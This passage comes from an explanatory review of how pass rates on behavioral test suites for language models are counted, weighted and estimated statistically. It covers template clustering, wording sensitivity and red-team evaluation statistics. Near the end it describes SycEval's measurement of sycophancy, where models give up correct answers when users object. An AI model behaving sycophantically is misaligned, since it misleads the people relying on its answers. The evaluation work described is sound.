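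Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PlanningBench*, report both counts. They gave language models 467 planning problems, such as drawing up work schedules or travel routes under many constraints. Each problem comes with a checklist, and another language model judges whether the plan meets each item. The strict score, which they treat as the main one, is the share of plans that meet every item. The lenient score is the average share of items met. These are some of the results, in percent:

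| | Plans passing all checks | Checks passed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-xhigh | 63.17 | 92.35 |
| GPT-5.4-high | 58.56 | 84.60 |
| GPT-5.4-medium | 58.09 | 90.03 |
| Qwen3-14b | 0.00 | 25.69 |
| Qwen3-8b | 0.00 | 22.79 |

GPT-5.4-medium passed 90.03% of the checks, but only 58.09% of its plans passed all of them. Zhao and colleagues prefer to count only the plans that pass every check, because one wrong decision can make a whole plan unusable. For example, a hospital schedule that puts a nurse on two wards at once isn't much use even if it meets the other requirements.

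The ranking of two models can also depend on which count is used. GPT-5.4-high is ahead of GPT-5.4-medium by about half a point on the strict count, or roughly two plans, but behind by more than five points on the lenient one. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4-medium's failed plans still met about 76% of the checks on average, compared with about 63% for GPT-5.4-high's. Someone who intends to repair faulty plans by hand might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4-medium.

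The strict count can't separate the two small Qwen models, since neither solved a single problem. It also tends to fall as checklists get longer. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each check, it would complete 59% of plans with five checks and 21% of plans with 15. Real checks are not independent, but the best model, GPT-5.4-xhigh, also did worse on longer checklists, completing 63.4% of the problems with two to six checks and 40.0% of those with 15 or more. Some of that drop may come from harder problems rather than the counting, but strict scores still aren't comparable between suites whose checklists differ in length.

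Tests of agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, raise the same question about repeated attempts. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, in English and ten other languages, and ran every task three times. Their main score counts a task as solved if any of the three runs succeeds, and they also report the share of tasks on which all three succeed.

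Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus solved 95.6% of English search tasks in at least one of three runs, and GPT-5.4 solved 92.4%. When all three runs had to succeed, GPT-5.4 led with 70.1% to Claude's 67.7%. Each gap between the agents is only four or five tasks out of about 160, so neither is strong evidence about which agent is better. The drop of more than 20 points for both agents when every run had to succeed is much clearer.

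The counting rule also affects how large a weakness appears. Averaged over four types of task, Claude scored 9.1 points lower in the other languages than in English when one success in three runs was enough, and 17.5 points lower when all three runs had to succeed. Caciolai and colleagues conclude that Claude can still reach the solution within three attempts outside English, but much less consistently.

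The right count depends on what happens after a failure. If a user can pick the right one from three search results, success in any run is a fair measure. If an agent sends emails without anyone checking them first, a later success doesn't undo an earlier mistake, so the share of tasks it gets right every time is more useful.

### Weights for severity and use

In an equal-weight average, a missed death threat counts as much as a misread compliment. The obvious correction is to multiply each failure rate by a weight for how serious the failure is, add the results, and divide by the sum of the weights.

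In their user study, Ribeiro and colleagues similarly added up the participants' severity ratings, excluding ratings of 1, as well as counting bugs. The totals averaged 10.8 for people without guidance, 21.7 for those with the list of capabilities and 23.7 for those who also had templates. These totals support the same conclusion as the bug counts.

Adding severity ratings treats descriptions as quantities. If a minor bug is rated 2 and a severe bug 4, two minor bugs count as much as one severe bug, which most developers would not accept. A steeper scale could avoid this, for example by counting a severe bug as 50 minor ones, but someone would have to justify the 50. Supporters can reply that an unweighted average also assigns weights, since it counts every bug equally, and that equal weights are harder to justify than a rough estimate.

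Weights for use are based on how often each kind of input occurs. Combined with severity, they give an answer to the choice between the two BERT hate-speech models. BERT-D was right on 10.0 percentage points more of the hateful cases, and BERT-F on 12.5 points more of the harmless ones. Let r be the number of wrongly flagged posts that are as bad as one missed hateful post, and let h be the share of posts that are hateful. BERT-D causes less harm overall if

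r > 1.25 × (1 − h) / h

If half of all posts are hateful, BERT-D is better when r is above 1.25. If 5% are hateful, as in the tweets used to train BERT-F, there are 19 harmless posts for every hateful one, and BERT-D is better only when r is above about 24. In that case, the buyer has to decide whether one missed hateful post does more harm than 24 wrongful deletions.

The formula is only as accurate as the rates put into it. HateCheck's harmless cases closely resemble hateful ones, so either model is much more likely to misclassify them than an ordinary post about the weather. On typical harmless posts, the difference between the models could therefore be far smaller than 12.5 points, or even reversed, which would change the threshold of 24. To weight by use properly, the buyer would need to know how often posts like those in each functionality appear on the platform.

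Weighting by use can also hide failures on rare inputs. If reclaimed slurs make up one post in 10,000, a filter that deletes all of them loses almost nothing in its score, although the deletions fall mainly on the communities it should protect. Supporters of weighting could reasonably assign those failures a higher severity, but a fixed minimum pass rate for each functionality protects these communities more directly.

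### Minimum thresholds

Minimum thresholds require a system to reach a certain pass rate on every functionality, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. CheckList's severity scale contains a rule of this kind, because a single bug rated 5 disqualifies a model.

In HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues highlight every pass rate below 50%, the level that random guessing would reach. A buyer who required at least 50% on each functionality would reject all four systems. Perspective, which leads on every average above, falls short on four functionalities, including the two that test posts objecting to someone else's hate speech. BERT-F falls short on eight, BERT-D on ten and SiftNinja on 19. By this count BERT-F is better than BERT-D, although its average by case is lower.

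A threshold hides how far a system's score is from it. With a 50% minimum, Perspective's 3.8% on harmless sentences that negate hate and BERT-D's 48.0% on hateful words spelled with numbers each count as one failure. The result also depends on whether the buyer applies the threshold to each test or to the average for a capability. Perspective passed 96.4% of the hateful cases that use negation, so its average for negation is 50.1%. It would pass a 50% minimum for negation while getting nearly every harmless negated sentence wrong.

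Defenders of thresholds use them to decide which systems are acceptable, then choose among those systems with a score. This works well if at least one system passes. If none does, the buyer has to drop the threshold, lower it, or decide which failures to tolerate, and the last two options bring back the trade-offs that the threshold was supposed to rule out. Small functionalities are another problem because, with only 30 cases, one answer changes the pass rate by 3.3 points and can decide whether a system is accepted.

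### Reporting the full profile

A paper can also publish all the pass rates and let readers weigh them, instead of combining them with a formula. CheckList and HateCheck both do this. BELUGA reports a score as well as a colored grid, which shows the average in the first column and each functionality in the columns after it.

A profile keeps the information that an average discards, but readers must weight the results themselves. Two people can look at the same 29 rows and choose different systems without being able to say exactly where they disagree. Long tables also make authors more likely to print only a selection, as Ribeiro and colleagues did.

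Each row of a profile is itself an average. Röttger and colleagues also sorted HateCheck's template cases by the group they mention, with 421 cases for each of seven groups. BERT-D classified 69.1% to 73.9% of cases correctly for six of the groups, but only 34.9% for women. BERT-F got 37.1% right for disabled people and 52.3% for women, compared with 74.3% for gay people. A table with one row per functionality hides these differences because every row combines all the groups.

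Defenders of profiles can answer that anyone with the individual results can sort them again, which is impossible with a single published score. HateCheck provides every test case with a label for the group it mentions, so a developer who runs a model on the suite can check for the same problem. If the case-level results are published, a supporter of scores can also try different weights, and a buyer who uses a threshold can set it at the level the decision requires.

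## The view that a pass rate is a statistical estimate

A pass rate, or any score that combines pass rates, describes how a system did on the cases in a suite. People who treat the pass rate as an estimate regard those cases as a sample from a larger population, as a pollster regards survey respondents. If the tester can define that population and has drawn the cases from it at random, the pass rate supports a positive claim about how the system would do on the whole population, with a stated margin of error.

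### The rule of three

The simplest claim of this kind is about a system that has passed every case. If the system fails on a share p of the population and the tester draws n cases independently, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 cases in a row only about 5% of the time, so 300 passes without a failure are good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%.

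To find the bound for any number of cases, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent cases with no failures, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. They call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above this bound would pass every case less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely a high failure rate was before the test.

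*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report no deaths or complications from new procedures. It gives the formula for samples of more than 30. HateCheck's smallest functionality has exactly 30 cases, so even if they were a random sample, a perfect result would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10%.

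The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several bounds. Suppose a system passes 100 independent cases in each of 29 functionalities. Each functionality has a bound of 3%, so a buyer who averages the bounds will conclude that the overall failure rate could be as high as 3%. But the 2,900 passes together put the average failure rate below about 0.1%.

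*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends a Bayesian estimate, in which the tester starts with a prior, which describes how likely different failure rates seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. A developer whose last five versions each failed 10% of such cases has good reason to expect some failures from the new one, but the rule of three does not account for those earlier results. However, people disagree about priors, and even priors meant to be neutral give different answers. After 20 passes out of 20, two common ones give expected failure rates of 4.5% and 2.4%.

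### Drawing cases in proportion to use

Engineers who study software reliability sample from a definite population. A book from the National Academies Press describes it as the set of all possible scenarios of use, each represented according to how often it occurs. To draw cases from it, engineers write an operational profile, a complete list of the things the software does for its users, with the probability of each.

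John Musa, the engineer most closely associated with the method, gives the example of a telephone service (Musa, 1999). He assigns a probability of 0.18 to one kind of voice call when someone answers, 0.17 to the same kind when nobody answers, and 0.15 to fax calls. A tester with time for 1,000 cases would run about 180, 170 and 150 of these. If the service failed on every fax call, the test would show a failure rate of about 15%, which is also the share of uses that would fail. If the tester instead divided the cases equally among 20 operations, the same fault would produce a failure rate of 5%.

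Drawing test cases in proportion to how often they occur in use has the same effect as weighting pass rates by use afterward. The plain pass rate then estimates how the system will do in use, and the rule of three applies to it directly.

For a hate-speech filter, the equivalent would be a random sample of the posts that a platform receives, with people labeling each one. Such a sample contains few rare inputs. If one post in 10,000 contains a reclaimed slur, a random sample of 1,000 posts has about a 90% chance of containing none. Testers can get around this by sampling each kind of post separately and weighting the results. A behavioral suite is a little like this, with functionalities as the kinds of post, but testers write the cases themselves, usually from templates, instead of drawing them from real posts.

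### Why cases from one template count for less

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for another. Template cases usually aren't independent. The imaginary system from the first section failed "I can't say I love the …" with every noun, so the second and third failures added very little information.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed a correction for language-model tests. He treats the questions as draws from a larger, unseen population of questions and works out the standard error, which measures how far a pass rate would typically vary from one such draw to another. For independent cases with a pass rate s̄ it is

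SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n )

When questions come in groups, or clusters, Miller borrows the clustered standard error from the social sciences:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ is 1 if case i passes and 0 if it fails, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different cases in the same cluster. The products roughly cancel when the cases in a cluster are unrelated, but most are positive when the cases tend to pass or fail together, which increases the error.

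The imaginary system passed nine of its twelve cases, so the ordinary standard error of its pass rate is 12.5 percentage points. If each combination of negation and verb, such as "can't say I love", is treated as a cluster of three sentences, the clustered standard error is 21.7 points, the same as for four independent cases with a 75% pass rate. Adding four more nouns expands the suite to 28 cases and reduces the ordinary standard error to 8.2 points, but the clustered standard error stays at 21.7 because the new sentences contain no new combinations.

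Miller also calculated both errors for Anthropic's models on real tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates the same math problems into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. Because the correction varies between tests, evaluators have to measure it for each one.

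Survey statisticians express the same idea as a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error). With m cases per template and a correlation ρ between the results of cases from the same template, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 when results within a template are unrelated (ρ = 0) and m when they always match (ρ = 1). Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. On DROP, the standard error roughly tripled, so the design effect was about nine and each question provided about a ninth as much information as an independent one.

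Suppose that a system passes 500 cases, 100 from each of five templates. If the cases are independent, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.6%. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 500 cases count as about 10 and the bound rises to about 26%. Other values of ρ give:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of cases | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
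| 0.1 | 46 | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

Longer word lists barely help, because with ρ at 0.5, five templates count as at most ten cases no matter how many sentences they produce. If the tester instead spread the same 500 cases over 50 templates, they would count as about 91 and the bound would be 3.2%.

These bounds are approximate because an effective sample size is not a count of real trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate and ρ describes how widely those rates vary. For the five templates with ρ at 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 11%, which is lower than 26% but still far above 0.6%. The bound is lower because the model includes templates on which the system fails only occasionally, and 100 cases have a good chance of exposing such a template.

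A bigger problem is that testers can't estimate ρ, the correlation between results, from a test in which every case passes, because the results don't vary. They have to assume a value or take one from a system that failed some cases. For the BERT model from Röttger and colleagues that handled two reclaimed slurs but not the other three, the correlation among cases with the same slur is close to 1. Another system may fail in a different pattern, so a borrowed value is only a guess.

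### Intervals for small test sets

Miller's 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the pass rate. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that researchers should not use the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

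The method fails most visibly when a system passes every test. The standard error is then zero, so after 20 passes out of 20 the interval runs from 100% to 100%, implying no uncertainty. The clustered formula also gives zero, because every difference from the average is zero. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend instead for independent questions, runs from about 84% to 100% for the same result.

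They also tested the methods on 80,000 simulated test sets with between 3 and 100 questions, for which they knew the true success rate. A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. With 100 questions, the normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. When the questions came in clusters, intervals with Miller's correction also contained the true rate too rarely on small sets. Only a Bayesian method that modeled the clusters produced intervals that contained it about 95% of the time at every size. This comparison favors the Bayesian method somewhat, because the simulated data came from the model it assumes. However, in further simulations with data that didn't match its prior, the method generally did no worse than the normal intervals.

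Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests, since they accept the normal method for tests with thousands of questions. But a behavioral suite with thousands of cases can still be too small for that method if the claim is about new templates. The relevant sample size is then closer to the number of templates than to the number of sentences, and few functionalities have hundreds of templates.

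### What a perfect result can prove

Kaur applies similar reasoning to red-team evaluations, in which evaluators try to make a model produce harmful output. The laboratory wants to know whether a result with no harmful output shows that the model is acceptable.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model produces harmful output at an elevated rate p. Under the other, the rate is a smaller share r of that, such as half. A perfect result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

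Λ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ]ⁿ

Suppose the evaluator thinks harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. After 520 prompts with no harmful output, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 43%, because few or no harmful outputs would be expected at either rate.

Kaur's two theorems follow from this formula. They assume independent prompts and an upper limit on how many an evaluator can afford. The first theorem is that above a certain harm rate, some affordable number of prompts is enough for a perfect result to shift the odds by whatever factor the evaluator requires. The second is that below that rate, no affordable number is enough. These are the numbers of prompts needed when the alternative is half the elevated rate:

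| Elevated harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

With a limit of 100,000 prompts, an evaluator can't even halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000. The mathematics is simple, as Kaur acknowledges, and largely restates the rule of three. It is useful because a laboratory can work out, before running a test, which claims a perfect result would support.

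The theorems also qualify the diagnostic view that a failure is better evidence than a pass. Kaur calculates that with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a perfect result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. The comparison is a little odd because both results favor the lower rate, since a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. If the question is whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all, one confirmed example is still much stronger evidence than any number of passes.

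A laboratory can also have experts try to draw out harmful output instead of using random prompts. Suppose a team of experts succeeds with 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, that single campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. At an elevated harm rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to reduce the odds as much. Kaur made up these rates for illustration. To use the argument, a laboratory would have to measure the team's success rates on both kinds of model, by trying the procedure on models it already knows to be unsafe or acceptable.

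The estimate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a long-outdated Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the four prompts could represent anything from four to 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. The share of harmful responses is the rate that matters to users, but readers can't calculate it from the published figures.

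### Results recalculated by template

Some recent studies report both ordinary and clustered intervals. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents break European law when they carry out ordinary requests. The researchers wrote 60 requests by hand and expanded them to 600. GPT-4.1 acted lawfully 49.5% of the time, with an ordinary 95% interval of 45.7% to 53.2% and a clustered one of 40.2% to 58.8%. The clustered interval is about 2.5 times as wide, so the 600 requests gave about as much precision as roughly 100 independent ones would have.

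The wider intervals also affect comparisons. The ordinary interval for GPT-4.1 lies entirely above the one for Qwen3 14B, which runs from 34.6% to 41.7%, but their clustered intervals overlap. The overlap doesn't show that the models are equally lawful. Both received the same requests, and Miller recommends comparing such models request by request, since some requests are harder for both. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference by about 29%.

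Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, used paired comparisons to check whether a small language model, Qwen3-4B, was improving with training. The model learned to predict what short programs print. It wrote its own practice programs, and the correct answers came from running them. Schröder ran the training with four different random seeds, for three rounds each, and tested the model after every round on 889 programs built from 25 templates.

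All twelve steps were statistically significant improvements when each program was counted separately. When the programs were clustered by template, the gains in the first two rounds remained significant, but in the third round the 95% interval excluded zero in only one of the four repetitions. In one of the other three, the new version got 99 programs right that the old one had missed and missed 55 that the old one had gotten right. If the programs were independent, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 times, but the clustered interval for the same gain includes zero.

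That result doesn't show that the third round was useless. Schröder later tested the same models on a new exam with 2,340 programs from 78 templates. The third round added 2.9 points on average over the four repetitions, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The first exam probably had too few templates to show a gain of that size reliably.

The new exam also revealed a bias in how the original exam's cases were chosen, which a clustered interval doesn't correct because it accounts only for similarity among cases. On the original exam, the first round's gains were significant by either method. On the new one, the share of right answers barely moved, from 8.3% to 8.7%. Schröder had built the original exam from programs that the untrained model got wrong, so the score on it had plenty of room to rise and almost none to fall.

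In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) in effect ran a large invariance test. They gave language models a passage about two people and a question that might invoke a stereotype, and asked which person, if either, the passage supported as the answer. They then introduced typos and informal spelling and removed punctuation, which should not change the answer. They produced 3,822 passages by combining each of 42 questions with 91 pairs of names.

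With all three kinds of noise at a realistic level, Llama-3.1-8B switched from "neither" to one of the people 288 times and never switched the other way. Qwen3-8B switched to a person 178 times and the other way 19 times. A few unusual templates don't explain these findings. When Ryu and colleagues compared the two kinds of switch within each of the 42 questions, switches toward a person were more common in 41 questions for Llama, with one tie, and in 39 for Qwen3, with two ties and one question that went the other way.

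For Gemma-4-12B, the split was 14 questions to six, with 22 ties, which could easily be chance. Gemma's 36 switches toward a person and 22 away were not significantly different when counted individually either, so the recalculation didn't change the conclusion. Gemma showed a significant difference with typos alone, 31 switches to nine, but the template check covered only the combined noise. Ryu and colleagues also point out that the same name pairs recur in every question, so a full analysis would have to allow for clustering by name as well.

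Researchers can check for the influence of single templates more directly. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how models respond to 300 pairs of safe and unsafe situations built from 43 template families. It repeated the analysis leaving out each family in turn, which shows whether the result depends on any one of them. It also recalculated its intervals by resampling whole families instead of individual pairs.

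### Templates that nobody sampled

Critics of this view can object that the formulas apply to cases drawn at random from a population, whereas test writers choose their templates by hand. Test writers often add a template because they expect it to reveal a fault, which makes the failure rate higher than it would be in ordinary use. They also miss faults they didn't think of, which makes the rate lower. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and clustering does not correct for either.

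Kaur makes a mathematical version of this objection. The inputs on which a model fails might be very rare among the test prompts and very common in use. Without an assumption that links the two, a perfect test result puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur's comparison of two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots gives some reason to doubt that assumption. On a scale of text similarity, prompts within the sets scored about 0.18 with one another but about 0.06 with the real messages. However, the real messages came from ordinary users, and the prompt sets may resemble actual attacks more closely.

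The best reply is that a clustered interval estimates only how much the pass rate could have changed if the same authors had written different templates. Miller describes his population as hypothetical, and for a behavioral suite it would consist of the templates they might have written. Uncertainty about performance in use is usually larger, so the interval is most useful as a minimum. If one system's lead over another is within that minimum uncertainty, a buyer has no reason to trust the lead on real inputs.

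Schröder handles the problem by matching each claim to a method. The program-by-program test supports a claim about two versions of a model on the exam's items. The clustered interval supports a claim about the kinds of programs in the templates, and only repeating the training with new seeds supports a claim about the training method. A tester could report a pass rate in the same way, saying whether it applies to the test sentences, to similar templates or to the messages users send.

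The reply holds for comparisons between systems and for warnings that a result is less precise than it looks. It doesn't justify a claim such as "this filter fails on fewer than 1% of posts", which would require cases from real use. Testers can partly address this by basing templates on a random sample of real messages, or by having several people write templates independently and treating each writer as a cluster. They can also measure how much the pass rate changes when they reword the templates. Sampling the functionalities is harder, because nobody has a complete list to draw them from.

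## How much failure rates depend on the wording of templates

A tester who writes "I can't say I love the food" could have written "I wouldn't say I love the food" instead. If a system passes one and fails the other, the pass rate for negation partly measures the tester's choice of words. This is a minor problem for people who use a suite only to find faults, because either failure is worth fixing. It matters more to those who put pass rates into a score or treat them as estimates, since two careful testers could write equivalent templates and get different numbers.

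### Reworded tests of social bias

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took 14 templates that other researchers had published for measuring social bias, wrote 90 rewordings and compared the results. They changed the tense, swapped active and passive voice, altered the punctuation, used synonyms or added a few words. A small group of language-processing experts voted on which rewordings to keep. The rewordings weren't designed to make the model fail, so the changes in results are not worst cases. All the results come from RoBERTa-base, a small version of RoBERTa that is now long out of date.

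Most of the measures in the study are bias gaps, meaning differences in how the model treats two groups, rather than pass rates. Gaps are more volatile than pass rates. Suppose a model passes 80% of the sentences about women and 82% of those about men. If a rewording shifts these rates to 79% and 83%, the gap doubles, although each rate has moved by only one point.

The first task was sentiment analysis, with templates such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]." For each template, a statistical test checked whether the model rated sentences about men or women as more positive. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 gave a different test result from the original. Nine lost a significant lead for men, three gained one, and one switched to a lead for women. These changes may be small, because a gap close to the significance threshold can cross it with hardly any change in size. Men had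 a significant lead in 28 of the 40 rewordings.

The second task was to decide whether one statement follows from another. The single template produces pairs like "A doctor bought a coat" and "A woman bought a coat". The doctor may or may not be a woman, so the right answer is always "neutral", and the measure is the gap between the pass rates for female and male words. With the original template, the model was right 11.4 points less often for female words than for male ones. In the passive voice, it was right 17.5 points more often for female words. Seshadri and colleagues also measured the average probability that the model gave to the right answer. The gap in that probability changed direction and shrank from 3.7 points to 0.7, which is the 81% reduction they report.

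The third task was to detect toxic comments. The measure of bias compares the model's error rate for each identity term, such as the name of a religion, with its overall error rate:

bias = |overall rate − rate for term 1| + |overall rate − rate for term 2| + …

The figures below use the rate at which the model missed toxic sentences.

| Template | Cases | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| [NAME] is a [ADJ] [IDENTITY] | 72,000 | 1.21 | 2.80 |
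| Being [IDENTITY] is [ADJ] | 1,600 | 1.91 | 3.42 |
| You are a [ADJ] [IDENTITY] | 1,600 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| [VERB] [IDENTITY] | 400 | 5.60 | 2.19 |
| I am/hate [IDENTITY] | 100 | 1.96 | 6.41 |
| All cases | 75,700 | 1.22 | 2.77 |

One template supplies 95% of the cases, so it largely determines the total, which rose by 127%. Bias fell by 61% on the fourth template, but its 400 cases barely affect the total. If all templates were weighted equally, the average would rise by 41%, from 2.18 to 3.08.

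The largest change came from a fill-in-the-blank task with the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", which measured the share of character traits that the model associates more with men than with women. For negative traits, the share was 21.1% with the original template and averaged 55.3% over four rewordings, an increase of 162%. A balanced model would score around 50%, so this increase brought the average closer to balance. The differences between individual rewordings are more worrying, since the share was 71.0% with "was" instead of "is" and 2.7% with "can be described as". Depending on the wording, a researcher could have concluded that the model associates negative traits mostly with men or almost entirely with women.

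Some of the rewordings change the meaning, and Seshadri and colleagues say that theirs need not be strictly equivalent. One replaces a sentence about how a person feels with one about the situation the person is dealing with. In the fill-in-the-blank task, "is prone to being" usually introduces something bad, so it sounds odd with good traits. But changes in meaning can't explain all the differences in failure rates, since replacing "is" with "was" is a very small change.

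### Pass rates within a single test

Pass rates also vary with wording, although the evidence is thinner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*, MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues (2024) tested two classifiers that search social media for reports of harmful drug effects. BioRedditBERT was trained on medical texts, and XLM-RoBERTa is a general multilingual model. They performed nearly identically on a held-out test set, each finding 68% of the real reports.

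The suite had 99 basic templates covering four capabilities. MacPhail and colleagues plotted the pass rate of each template and found that the rates differed between templates within every test except those on beneficial effects. They conclude that the wording of a template affects whether a model can handle a capability, and that testers need a wide range of wordings.

In their tests on the order of events, pass rates depended heavily on wording. An effect counts as harmful only if it came after the drug. When the template expressed this order with a word like "before", as in "I started taking {drug} before I experienced {ade}", BioRedditBERT passed 48% of the cases and XLM-RoBERTa 25%. When it gave a single time, as in "3 months ago I started being treated with zoloft, now…", they passed 90% and 80%. Both models were well below the held-out 68% with the first wording and above it with the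 second, so a tester who used only one wording would have judged them very differently depending on which it was. The gap between the models also shrank from 23 points to 10.

The results on beneficial effects were steady because the models mislabeled 96% of the cases as harmful, including most of those in which the writer was pleased to have lost weight. This is close to labeling every case as harmful, so the steady results are not evidence of robustness.

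### Rewording tests on newer models

Newer models are still sensitive to wording, some much more than others. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) tested decision models, which give a probability for each of several labels instead of writing text. One task was to rate the average intelligence of a place's residents from 0.0 to 9.9. An unbiased model would rate every place the same or at random, so they checked whether the ratings correlate with infant mortality, which they used as a stand-in for poor living conditions.

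Two of the models were closed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and TypeSafe's Jev-1.14. Because the original template was public, their developers could have tuned them to look unbiased on its exact wording. To check for this, Wongso and colleagues reworded it in four ways and ran each version on 500 places. These are the results for intelligence when the models received only coordinates:

| Version | Luna: correlation | Luna: refusals | Jev: correlation |
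|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.48 | 10% | −0.75 |
| Reworded introduction | −0.41 | 4% | −0.75 |
| Paraphrased topic | −0.58 | 0% | −0.73 |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.21 | 17% | −0.72 |
| Reversed scale | −0.49 | 61% | −0.76 |

Neither model showed weaker bias specifically under the original template, so the check showed no sign of such tuning. Jev never refused, and its correlation hardly changed. GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate rose from 10% to 61% when 0.0 stood for the highest intelligence, but fell to zero when the question was worded "How smart the people who live here are".

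These refusals can distort the study's main bias score, which multiplies the correlation by the spread of the ratings and by the square of the share of questions answered. Based on the rounded figures, Luna's score would be about −0.039 with the original wording and −0.010 with the reversed scale. The apparent bias drops by almost three quarters, mostly because the model answers fewer questions, while the correlation stays about the same.

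A pass rate can also hold steady while individual results change. In another task, Wongso and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options for image questions. The accuracy of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, typically varied by less than half a point, but the open-weight decision models gave the same answer under all three orders for only 66% to 80% of the questions. Such changes cancel out in an average, but a developer who wants to fix particular faults needs to know about them, because a case that failed in one run may pass in the next only because the options are in a different order.

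Some changes between two wordings have nothing to do with wording. Many systems give varying answers to the same prompt, so a tester needs to know how often that happens before blaming a template. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured both kinds of change in 25 judges, language models that grade the output of other models. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Each judge received each instruction twice, and the effect of rewording is

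agreement between the two wordings − agreement when the same wording is repeated

When Llama 3 8B rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it always gave the same rating when a prompt was repeated, but did so for only 66.8% of reworded prompts, so rewording lowered agreement by 33.2 points. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating for 62.8% of reworded prompts and 63.0% of repeated ones, so nearly all its inconsistency would have appeared without any rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that such an inconsistent judge leaves little room for rewording to lower agreement further, so they don't interpret results where agreement on repeated prompts is below 90%.

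Averaged over the remaining judges, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on factual correctness, 4.5 on which of two responses is better, and 3.4 on which of two passages is more relevant. After adjusting for the likelihood that models from the same developer share weaknesses, only the first two effects were clearly above the study's two-point threshold for a meaningful effect. Most behavioral tests are more like the yes-or-no question about facts than the five-point coherence rating, so 5.7 points is probably the better guide for them. That figure is a rate of changed verdicts, however, and the pass rate would change less if some verdicts went from fail to pass while others went from pass to fail.

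### Templates that change two things at once

Wording can also mislead when a tester deliberately compares two templates. The difference in failure rates is informative only if the templates differ in nothing but the feature of interest. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) call any other feature that changes along with it a "template confound".

SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, measures sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give up its answer when a user objects. It compares objections made before the model has answered with objections made after. On math problems, it found sycophancy in 61.75% of cases with early objections and 56.52% with late ones, and attributed the difference to timing. But the wording of the objections also differs. An early objection has to name an answer, because the model hasn't yet given one to object to. At the two weakest of SycEval's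 four levels of objection, a late objection only tells the model that it is wrong.

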